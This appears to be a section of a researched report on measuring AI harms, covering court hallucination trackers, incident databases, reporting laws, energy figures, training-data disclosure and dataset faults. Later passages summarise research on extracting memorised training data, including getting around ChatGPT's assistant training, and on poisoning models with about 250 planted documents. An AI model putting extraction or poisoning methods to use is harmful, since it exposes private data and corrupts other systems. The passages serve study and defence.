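These rules make most of the entries credible, but they leave out many cases. A filing won't appear if nobody looks up the citation, if the lawyer withdraws it before the judge rules, or if the judge ignores it without comment. Hicks points out that AI can also produce weak arguments that hurt the client, and a judge has little reason to write about those. Charlotin told NPR in 2025 that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than he had found.

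British counts of AI problems in court cases depend heavily on which cases they include. The barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 cases by October 2026, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), but that total includes suspected ones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. The Bureau also included other problems with AI tools, such as a case in which a police officer had Microsoft's Copilot draft a victim's statement designed to get "the highest sentence". A tracker limited to invented citations could leave that case out, although it might be worse than most of the cases the tracker includes.

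Charlotin's total grew more than tenfold in 15 months, but that doesn't mean lawyers or chatbots became ten times worse. The count depends on several things at once:

recorded cases = filings written with AI × share with invented material × share that a court notices and writes about

If the number of filings written with AI quadrupled, courts became five times as likely to notice invented material and write about it, and the share of filings with invented material halved, the count would still rise tenfold (4 × 5 × ½ = 10). Nobody knows the real values, but use has certainly grown, and judges are more alert than they were. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

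Legal research tools that search documents before answering have had error rates of 17% to 33%, according to an article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. At these rates, drafts must contain far more false material than the database records. Either lawyers catch most of it before filing or courts miss most of it, and the database doesn't show which.

AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) provides some evidence of how severe the consequences of invented citations can be. In one case, the judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered three hours of training, but still granted part of the motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite invented citations because they are right on the merits. A New York judge warned that such errors waste the time and money of the court and the other side. In a case with higher stakes, a $21 million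 dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on an invented ruling.

Someone eventually caught the error in all of these cases. The worst outcome would be for a judge to decide a case on an invented precedent that nobody ever checks, and the database would not include that case.

### How incident databases collect cases

Incident databases are meant to record incidents across AI in general, as Charlotin does for courts. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and most reports are news articles. Editors decide whether a report describes a new incident or adds to one they already have. Outside groups then label the incidents by kind of harm, cause or technical failure, using several classifications, including the MIT repository's. Under the database's *List of taxonomies*, each group is responsible for its own labels.

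The OECD's monitor relies more on software, which searches news articles from around the world for possible incidents, groups articles about the same event and classifies them. This makes it faster and less dependent on volunteers, but it still depends on news coverage.

An event therefore has to interest a journalist before it can be recorded as an incident. A death after long conversations with a famous chatbot will probably make headlines in several countries, but small tax overpayments by a thousand people who followed a chatbot's advice probably won't, and many of those people will never learn that they overpaid. Coverage can also shrink as a type of event becomes common. The first lawyer to cite an invented case was international news, while the two-thousandth may get a paragraph in a local paper.

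Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't give a rate without the number of uses. These two products are invented:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in a year | 20 billion | 1 billion |
| Harmful incidents | 2,000 | 500 |
| Share that reach the press | 5% | 1% |
| Incidents in the database | 100 | 5 |
| Harmful incidents per billion uses | 100 | 500 |

Product A is five times safer per use, but the database alone would make it look 20 times as dangerous. To correct the count, a researcher would need the number of uses, which the companies have but seldom publish in enough detail, and the share of incidents that reach the press, which nobody knows. A study could estimate that share by following a random sample of users and checking how many of the incidents they experienced were reported in the news, but for rare harms the sample would have to be enormous.

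Even a simple count of incidents can depend on how they are defined. In slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop on incidents, Sean McGregor of the AI Incident Database distinguishes accidents, attacks on AI systems, and deliberate misuse. He adds that misuse becomes a security incident if the model wasn't supposed to carry out the request. Suppose a fraudster gets the same scam email from two models, one with restrictions and one without, and victims lose the same amount of money in each case. Both events are misuse, but the one in which the fraudster got around the restrictions is also a security incident.

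### What the NIST workshop found missing

The databases would improve if everyone recorded the same kinds of facts about each incident. McGregor still listed "common data fields" among the open tasks for NIST. A planned international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, is meant to supply them. Garris's slides on the project list existing schemes that its drafters have studied, including US systems for reporting faulty medical devices and unsafe consumer products. A standard form would make reports easier to combine but wouldn't increase their number.

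The workshop's report, IR 8621, came out in November 2026. NIST says it covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Security teams have had guidelines for responding to attacks for years, and NIST plans to update those guidelines. It is still exploring what new resources would help model developers prepare for incidents. NIST also wants a clearer division of responsibilities. This would help in cases such as a hospital's AI assistant giving a dangerous answer, where the hospital may have the patient's record and the developer the model's logs, and neither can explain the incident alone.

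The planned guidance may not cover the most common harms. According to slides from NIST's *AI Incident Management*, the work on misuse and malfunction will focus on harm to national security and public safety. A builder losing some work because an AI system invented a fraud conviction falls outside that focus.

### What the law requires firms to report

The main AI laws with reporting duties also focus on severe events. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. "Serious" covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, have a similar duty and must normally report within 15 days. But an amendment has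 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Such incidents include injuries caused by a loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage.

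Neither law would reveal much about the hypothetical health assistant and its 30 injuries a day. A rash isn't serious enough to report under the EU law, and 30 people injured separately by ordinary confabulation don't meet California's definition of a catastrophe. The EU law could cover a serious injury, but the company would first have to hear about it. A company that follows up complaints carefully will have more to report, so a high number of reports may be a sign of diligence.

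### Attributing breaches to AI

Counts are much better where the law requires every case to be reported, but the cause may still be unclear. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI.

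At the spring rate, the regulator would have received at most about 105 reports in 16 days, so the number rose roughly eightfold. AI may explain the extra 725, since attackers had recently gained much better tools, but other causes could produce a similar jump. If attackers break into one software supplier with 300 customers, all 300 may have to report a breach. Publicity can also lead companies to look for intrusions, and they may find some that happened months earlier.

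AI could also have contributed to some of the spring breaches, in which case the excess of 725 would underestimate the number of October breaches that involved AI.

The regulator would have to define involvement before it could count the breaches that involved AI. An attacker might use a chatbot to translate an email, or might have an AI agent find the weakness, break in and copy the data without help. Investigators would then need evidence from the breached companies, such as logs that show commands arriving faster than a person could type, or malicious code that contains instructions to a model. Such traces are often missing, and an attacker can use AI in ways that leave none on the victim's computers. Companies also file their first reports within days, usually before they know how the attackers got in.

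Investigating a random sample would be cheaper than investigating all 830. Suppose investigators examine 100 breaches, find evidence of AI in 40, rule it out in 30, and can't tell in the other 30. The share that involved AI would be between 40% and 70%, or 332 to 581 of the 830 breaches. Sampling error widens that range by roughly nine percentage points at each end. A larger sample would reduce the sampling error, but only better evidence from the breached companies would narrow the gap between 40% and 70%.

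An incident can involve AI without being caused by it. In an abstract for the NIST workshop, printed in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Neil Thompson of MIT says that AI creates new kinds of incidents and also changes the frequency and scale of familiar ones, such as fraud and cyberattacks. For familiar incidents, the important measure is uplift, the increase due to AI. If 500 breaches involved AI and the attackers would have managed 200 of them anyway, AI caused 300. Logs can't supply the figure of 200, because it counts the breaches that would have happened without AI. Researchers could estimate it with an uplift experiment in which professional testers attack copies of the same systems with and without AI. They could also check whether breaches rose most at companies with the kinds of weakness that AI tools are good at finding. Without such work, researchers can say little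 more than that AI caused "many" breaches.

The same question comes up about lawsuits. AI may be behind a surge of cases in US state courts, but this is hard to prove, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*.

### Energy per query

Published figures for energy use are hard to compare, even though energy should be the easiest impact to measure because companies can meter it themselves. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, but he didn't explain what the figure included. Two months later, Google reported 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini app and published its method. The French company Mistral had meanwhile given no energy figure per query, but estimated that a reply of about 400 tokens from its assistant caused 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide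 emissions, compared with Google's estimate of 0.03 grams.

Google's figure for the electricity used by a median prompt depends heavily on what it counts. Counting only the AI chips while they were working would give 0.10 watt-hours for the same prompt. The higher figure also includes ordinary processors and memory, spare machines kept ready for surges in demand, and the data centre's cooling and other overheads. A company that reported 0.10 under the narrow method could look more than twice as efficient as Google while using the same amount of electricity.

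The choice between a median and an average also matters. Suppose 99 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each, and one long task for an AI agent uses 50. The median is 0.24 watt-hours, but the average is 0.74, and the average determines the electricity bill. As people give models longer tasks, total consumption could rise even if the median prompt becomes more efficient.

Carbon figures depend on further choices. Google's figure of 0.03 grams takes account of the clean electricity the company buys. Generating the same 0.24 watt-hours on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour would emit about 0.1 grams, three times as much. Mistral's figure of 1.14 grams covers more of the life cycle, so most of the 38-fold difference between the two can't be attributed to efficiency.

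None of these per-query figures includes a full share of the model's training, and that share depends on how often people use the model. If training emitted 20,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, each reply's share would be 2 grams over 10 billion replies and 0.2 grams over 100 billion. A company that replaces its models every few months spreads each model's training emissions over fewer replies.

Incident databases give a count without the number of uses, while energy reports tend to give a rate per use without the total. At the median of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt, a billion prompts a day would need a constant supply of 10 megawatts, which is small for a modern data centre. The real total could be different, depending on the number of prompts and on everything the median leaves out, such as video generation and agents that run for hours.

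### Why the evidence comes late

The broadcasters collected their last answers on 10 June 2025, and the EBU published the results on 21 October. An audit of a product on sale can't begin until people are using it, so many of them may have received similar answers before the results came out. Case records usually take longer. Someone has to be hurt, notice it, suspect the AI system and tell a journalist, a court or a regulator, who may take months to reach a conclusion. If it took 90 days to recognise that the health assistant's answers were injuring 30 people a day, 2,700 people would have been injured by then.

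Companies can shorten the delay by monitoring their own services. A developer that reviews a sample of conversations can find a dangerous answer within hours, before the user has acted on it, although it may never learn whether the user did. Slides from the workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish formal reports to a government from a continuous exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and governments. A formal report might not be due until a patient has died, but the exchange is meant to prevent harm. For example, a developer that finds its model recommending a fatal combination of drugs can warn the others, who can test their own models the same day.

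## Evidence about training data and supply chains

A developer who learns that a model recommends a fatal combination of drugs still has to find the cause. Tests, experiments and incident records may not show it, because they all start from a system's outputs. An evaluator who could inspect the training data and the other components might find some faults before they hurt anyone.

### What the training data would show

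Suppose an evaluator has a test of 500 questions and all the text a developer used to train a model. She can search that text for long runs of words from each question. If she finds 100 of the questions there, and the model got all 100 right but only 60% of the other 400, its overall score is 68%. The better estimate of its ability is 60%, which she could not calculate without the training data. Her search would also miss translated or reworded questions, so the overlap she finds is a minimum.

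The same kind of search can find phone numbers, medical details and passages from copyrighted books, and count the copies of each. Finding a book wouldn't prove that the developer broke the law, because the developer may have bought a licence or a court may consider the use fair.

The share of each language in a model's training data is fairly easy to measure. If one word in ten million is Quechua, poor answers in Quechua are no surprise, and the obvious remedy is more Quechua text. An outsider who sees only the poor answers can't rule out a fault in post-training, which would need a different remedy. Gaps in the coverage of social groups are harder to find, even with full access to the data, because few web pages give the author's age, class or ethnicity.

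Training data shows only what a model could have learned. For example, a model may reproduce a home address that appears 500 times in its data but not one that appears once. An evaluator who has the data would still have to test the model to find out which addresses it reveals.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders rarely get this kind of access. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third and latest edition, scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their main model. Twenty of the indicators cover training data, including its size, its mix of languages, its largest sources and whether any third party has direct access to it.

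The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Companies scored lowest, averaging 9.2, on the 34 indicators about the resources used to build a model, mainly data and computing power. Midjourney and Mistral scored zero on these, and OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic scored three at most. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported, so nobody outside the companies could do the calculation that lowered 68% to 60%.

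The fall from 58 to 41 overstates the change in companies' behaviour. Wan and colleagues rewrote the index for 2025, adding 55 new indicators, keeping nine unchanged, and deliberately making some of the rest harder to satisfy. Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier. But some of the decline is real. For instance, AI21 Labs disclosed its training energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*.

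The scoring seems fairly reliable. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time (a kappa of about 0.75). For six companies that didn't submit reports, the team also had an AI agent search for public information. On data and computing, the agent found at most one indicator per company that the human researchers had missed, so careless searching probably doesn't explain the low scores.

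A company can score high without disclosing everything. It can earn a point by naming its five largest sources of a certain kind of data, which may leave out thousands of smaller ones, or by explaining that another firm holds the information. Publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal what went into them. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their models but scored only 32 and 26.

The index measures how much developers disclose about their training data, not the quality of the data. A developer that had removed every test question and phone number could still score zero if it disclosed nothing about the data.

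### Two disclosure laws

The EU and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data:

| | EU AI Act | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Developers of generative AI systems made available to Californians since January 2022 |
| What they must publish | Types and amounts of data, lists of sources, use of synthetic data, and steps taken to respect copyright and remove illegal content | A high-level summary covering 12 categories of information |
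| Start date | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for older models | 1 January 2026 |
| Position in late 2026 | The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | In force while xAI challenges it in court |

The EU's template for public summaries of training data covers public datasets, licensed data, web pages and data from users, but it requires a narrative description rather than technical detail, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems in 2026 but did not change the dates for these summaries, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company that doesn't comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater.

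WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* notes that the Commission won't audit the content of the training data, although it can act on complaints or on alerts from a panel of independent experts. The Commission could therefore punish a company that publishes no summary of its training data, but it would have trouble noticing that a summary left something out.

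California's law addresses similar issues. According to Goodwin (2026), it requires developers to post a high-level summary on their own websites. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law "modest on its face".

Such summaries describe sources, but evaluators often need to know about single documents. An author might learn that a developer used a particular collection of books and check whether hers is in it, but she probably couldn't learn whether a crawler had copied one of her articles from a news site. A developer could also describe its sources honestly without knowing that one of them, a programming forum, contained half the questions in a popular coding test.

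### Why developers withhold data

xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, makes the trade-secret argument in its lawsuit. It told the court that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports that the company added in a later motion that developers spend a lot of time and money finding good data. The argument has some merit. Competing developers can buy the same chips and read the same research, so the choice of data may be one of the few advantages a company can keep. If a rival learned that a small archive of engineering manuals had greatly improved a model, it could license the same archive.

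In March 2026 the judge refused to block the law while xAI's case continued, finding that the company had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, argued in a brief to the appeals court that people need the disclosures to make informed choices as consumers and citizens (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). CAIDP, a group that supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming data it took from other people as its own secret, and reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026).

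Legal exposure is another reason for developers not to publish their training sources. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books, and a published list of sources would help other plaintiffs find similar cases. This is a better reason for the company than for the public, since some of those plaintiffs would be right. But courts haven't decided which uses are fair, and a developer could spend years defending conduct that turns out to be lawful.

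Developers can also cite security risks. An attacker with a list of the websites a company collects data from every month would know where to plant harmful text. Publishing the data itself would be worse, because it would spread any personal details and illegal images the data contained.

These are good reasons not to publish everything, but they are much weaker when a developer is asked a narrow question. A developer could search its training data for an evaluator's 500 questions and report only that 100 of them appeared, which would give nothing useful to a competitor or an attacker. The evaluator would have to trust the developer's search unless an auditor repeated it under a confidentiality agreement. IBM earned all 34 points for data, computing and related resources in the transparency index, so a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. However, IBM sells mainly to other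 companies and may have less to lose than a company whose business depends on having the best chatbot.

### Extracting memorised text

Outsiders can sometimes get a model to reproduce its training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) used OpenAI's GPT-2 to generate hundreds of thousands of passages. They selected 1,800 to which the model seemed to assign unusually high probability and, with OpenAI's help, checked them against the original data. They found that 604 were memorised. Thirty-two of the memorised passages contained contact details, half of them for private individuals, and some of the memorised text appeared in only one training document.

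In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) tested what makes memorisation more likely. They gave models the beginning of a passage from their publicly available training data and checked whether they continued it word for word. Larger models memorised more, and passages repeated many times in the training data were more likely to be memorised. Longer prompts also brought out more memorised text. A model with six billion weights completed 33% of the sampled passages when given 50 tokens and 65% when given 450. These shares are far higher than for ordinary training text because the researchers deliberately included many repeated passages in the sample. They estimated that the model had memorised at least 1% of its training data as a whole.

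A model that refuses to reproduce its training data may still have memorised it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found a way around ChatGPT's training as an assistant and recovered over 10,000 memorised passages for about $200. They didn't have OpenAI's training data, so they identified memorised passages by comparing the output with their own large collection of web text. They would have missed any memorised passage that wasn't in that collection.

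Copyright cases depend on longer passages. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found that most models hadn't memorised most of the books tested. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel. The average for all books would therefore be of little use in assessing any particular author's claim.

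Extraction can provide strong evidence that a text was in a model's training data, but it can't show that a text was absent. A model that recites two pages of an obscure novel was almost certainly trained on them, but if it fails to recite them, the researcher may just have used the wrong prompt. The method also works better on famous texts, because they appear on many websites. It is less likely to reveal a private person's address that appeared only once, although that leak would matter more to her than a leaked passage would to a best-selling novelist.

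### Guessing whether a text was in the data

Membership inference is a way of guessing whether a model's training data contained a particular text, even if the model doesn't reproduce it. The simplest version measures the probability the model assigns to each word. This is usually slighthigher for text the model was trained on than for similar text it wasn't, so the researcher sets a threshold and guesses that any text scoring above it was in the training data.

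Researchers often judge membership inference attacks by the probability that the attack gives a random text from the training data a higher score than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several attacks on models with up to 12 billion weights and public training data. For most kinds of text, the attacks barely beat guessing.

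The researchers give two main explanations. The first is that developers train large models on so much text that the model sees most passages only once or a few times, so each has very little effect on it. The second is that text outside the training data can overlap with text in it. A news article that wasn't in the data may quote the same press release as 20 articles that were, so the model predicts much of it well.

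Some earlier membership inference attacks had looked much better because of how researchers tested them. The researchers used texts from before a model was trained as examples of training data and later texts as examples of other data. An attack could then succeed by recognising newer topics and phrases, even if it couldn't tell whether a text had been in the training data. When Duan and colleagues compared texts from the same distribution, most of the advantage disappeared.

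More computing power improves tests of whether a text was in a model's training data, but not enough to make them reliable. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many comparison models with and without particular texts to learn how each text normally affects a model. Their test still scored below 0.7 in practical settings, and few outsiders could afford to train comparison models at the size of a commercial one.

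Weak evidence about single texts can add up to strong evidence about a collection. Suppose an attack flags 55% of texts from the training data and 45% of other texts. If an article had an even chance of being in the data, a flag raises that probability only to 55%. A newspaper with 1,000 articles would expect about 550 flags if all of them were in the data and about 450 if none were. That difference is more than six standard deviations if the flags are independent. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) presents a test based on this principle, which produced no false positives in the paper's experiments.

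The newspaper would still have to establish the 45% by running the attack on similar articles that the developer couldn't have seen, such as unpublished drafts from the same years. Many authors don't have enough of those. If the newspaper instead used articles published after the model was trained, the comparison would have the same problem with dates as the earlier attacks.

### Comparing old questions with new ones

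An evaluator who can't search for leaked test questions can write new questions. If a model does much better on the old questions than on new ones of the same difficulty, it has probably learned something about the old test that doesn't carry over to the new questions.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI compared models' accuracy on GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems that developers had used for years, with their accuracy on 1,205 new problems. People wrote the new problems without AI help, and the team matched them to GSM8K on measures such as how many steps each problem took and how often people solved it. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, and several families of models did worse at almost every size. The leading models of the time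 showed little or no drop.

The researchers also checked whether memorization could explain the gap. Models that assigned a higher probability to the wording of the old problems tended to have larger gaps, but this accounted for only about a third of the variation (r² = 0.36). A developer may also have chosen among versions of a model by their GSM8K scores, or trained on problems written to resemble the test. Both inflate the score even when the test itself is not in the training data.

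The comparison is valid only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. If the new problems had been 3% harder, an uncontaminated model would have shown a drop of about that size. The leading models' small drops suggest that the two sets were similarly hard, because a difference in difficulty should have affected those models too. New questions may stop being useful for this test once researchers publish them, because developers' crawlers can then collect them, so Scale AI initially kept its problems private.

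Contamination, where test prompts end up in a model's training data, can make the model look safer as well as more capable than it is. MLCommons therefore keeps half of its AILuminate prompts secret, but many other safety tests are entirely public.

### Faults in shared datasets

Faults in a shared dataset can spread to every company that uses it, which NIST lists as a value-chain risk. Researchers have counted some of these faults.

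In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test datasets of images, text and sound. Software flagged labels that looked wrong, and crowdworkers checked a selection of them. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, rising to at least 6% in the main test set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs. Once the researchers corrected the labels, smaller models often did better than larger ones on the images that had been mislabelled, apparently because the larger models had learned to reproduce the systematic mistakes.

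An error rate of 3.3% in the answer key matters more as models improve. It makes little difference to a comparison between a model that gets 30% of answers wrong and one that gets 40% wrong. But a model that is wrong 1% of the time would appear to be wrong about 4% of the time, and most of its recorded mistakes would actually be errors in the key. Northcutt and colleagues studied older datasets, mostly of images, so the 3.3% isn't an estimate for current chatbot tests.

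Datasets can also contain illegal material. For *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned images. Developers had used the list to train image generators. Relying mainly on digital fingerprints of known abuse images, he found 3,226 entries that he suspected led to child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 images. The German non-profit that created the dataset withdrew it and released a cleaned version the following year.

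The 3,226 suspected entries made up roughly one in 1.8 million. A random sample of a million images would more likely than not have contained none of them, so the fingerprints were essential. Fingerprints can't detect abuse images that nobody has reported, so the count is probably too low. It also doesn't measure how much the images contributed to a generator's ability to produce new ones.

Thiel could do this search only because the dataset was public. There would have been no such report about a company's private dataset, even if it contained ten times as many abuse images. Counts of known faults therefore tend to make open datasets look worse than closed ones, much as incident databases make famous products look more dangerous.

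Attackers can also add harmful text to training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents affected models with 600 million and 13 billion weights to a similar degree, even though the larger model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, so that larger datasets would dilute the attack.

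If an attack needed 0.1% of a billion documents, the attacker would have to plant a million of them, and an inspector who read a few thousand at random would probably notice. If there are only 250 planted documents in the billion, a random sample of a million has about a 22% chance of containing one or more. But the experiment caused a narrow and fairly harmless fault, in models much smaller than today's leading ones. It doesn't show that 250 documents would produce more dangerous behaviour, or that such a fault would survive a developer's filters and post-training. It also can't show how often anyone attempts such an attack, which we would need to know to estimate the risk.

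### Different models, same mistakes

A company can try to protect itself from faults in one supplier's model by using another supplier's model to check the answers. This works best if the two models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models that picked at random from the three wrong answers to a four-choice question would agree 33% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

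Suppose a bank uses two models that are each wrong on 10% of questions, and a person reviews every question on which they disagree. If the models' errors were independent and random, both would be wrong on 1% of questions and would give the same wrong answer on only 0.33%. If both were wrong on 5% of questions and gave the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the reviewer would not see the errors on 3% of all questions, nine times as many. The 5% is hypothetical, since the size of the overlap depends on the models and the task.

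Agreement on a wrong answer doesn't prove that the models have a supplier in common. Some wrong answers are plausible enough that people choose them too, and a mistake in an answer key can make two models that answered correctly appear to share an error. But for a bank that wants an independent check, the cause matters less than whether the second model misses much of what the first one missed. The same applies when one developer's model grades another's. A second grader's approval is weaker evidence than it seems if both graders are likely to accept the same false answer.

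### Tracing a fault to one supplier

When a product gives a harmful answer, the company that sells it may want to know which supplier is responsible. The obvious test is to replace one component at a time and see whether the fault disappears.

A hypothetical bank's assistant misstates loan terms in 2% of its answers. The bank replaces the language model and the rate falls to 0.2%. It then puts the old model back, replaces the search tool instead, and again gets 0.2%. Each component seems to cause 90% of the errors, which adds up to 180%. This happens because the search tool sometimes cuts a table of interest rates in half, and the old model fills in the missing figures with guesses, whereas the new one would request them. Each supplier could fairly claim that its product had passed its own tests.

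Often the bank can't run this experiment. It may be unable to replace the model because it comes as part of a larger package from a software company that rents it from the developer. The developer may have updated the model since the complaint, so the fault no longer appears. At an error rate of 2%, the bank would also need thousands of answers to compare two versions reliably.

If the fault is in the model, tracing it to the training data is even harder. The bank doesn't have the data, and the developer may find that no single document led to the answer, because the model combined patterns from thousands of them.

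### How US bank examiners approach vendor risk

Regulators hold the user of the technology responsible for managing it because they can't wait until every fault has been traced. On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, issued a framework for its examiners on banks' use of what it calls SI, including AI agents. The framework has sixteen components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance.

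The OCC puts vendor risk mainly under assurance, meaning evidence that a bank's controls keep working, alongside testing, documentation and internal audit. Under this approach, banks check a supplier repeatedly rather than approving it once, which makes sense because a developer may change its model at any time. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If a supplier's model wrongly rejects loan applicants, for example, examiners would treat the problem as part of the bank's existing credit and compliance risks.

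How closely examiners look at a system depends on what could go wrong. The OCC suggests that a simple program with authority to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. A bank can make that judgement without knowing anything about a model's training data, as long as it knows what the system is allowed to do and whether a person checks its work.

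Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank's inventory of its systems may record where they came from, and that data governance may cover the quality, history and representativeness of the data. Banks may also adapt how they validate a system if it relies on a third party's model or one that changes continuously. Internal reports may include concentrations, for example if 30 of a bank's systems depend on the same model.

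Nearly all of this is optional. The OCC's framework for bank examiners sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The April 2026 version of the OCC's older guidance on models discusses how to validate products from vendors, but excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing fast.

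In September 2026, four US regulators proposed new guidance on suppliers to replace their 2023 guidance. Under the proposal, banks would remain liable for what suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities for them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). This liability gives banks a strong reason to question suppliers closely, but it doesn't oblige suppliers to answer.

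Small banks are in the weakest position. The OCC has warned that mergers among essential suppliers, including AI providers, can leave community banks with less bargaining power. According to Campbell (2026), in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, regulators have also complained that the firms that run banks' core systems sometimes share little information and can disrupt checks. A small bank that asks a large developer about its training data may get no reply. It could switch suppliers, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the next supplier's model may well make many of the same mistakes.

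## Expert estimates and numerical risk models

A small bank that can't find out what went into its supplier's model must still decide how much to spend on protecting itself from the model's faults. Governments and developers have the same difficulty with risks that have caused little recorded harm. When data are lacking, they can ask experts to estimate a risk as a whole, or they can split it into parts, ask experts about each part and calculate the overall risk.

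### How structured elicitation works

When experts discuss a risk as a group, the most senior or confident person may sway the rest. The Delphi method is meant to prevent this. Each expert first anonymously gives an estimate and the reasons for it. The organisers then show everyone the spread of estimates and the reasons, and each expert can revise their estimate. The organisers may repeat this process several times.

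Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 40% while most others say 5%. She may discover from their comments that she counted any loss above $1 billion while they counted only losses above $100 billion. She may then lower her estimate because the disagreement was only about the definition. If she still says 40% using their definition, she disagrees with them about the risk itself, and the organisers should report that. But people may also move towards the majority just because it is the majority, so agreement in the last round doesn't show that the group is right.

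### What 272 experts estimated

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* to compare the 24 risks in the MIT repository. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

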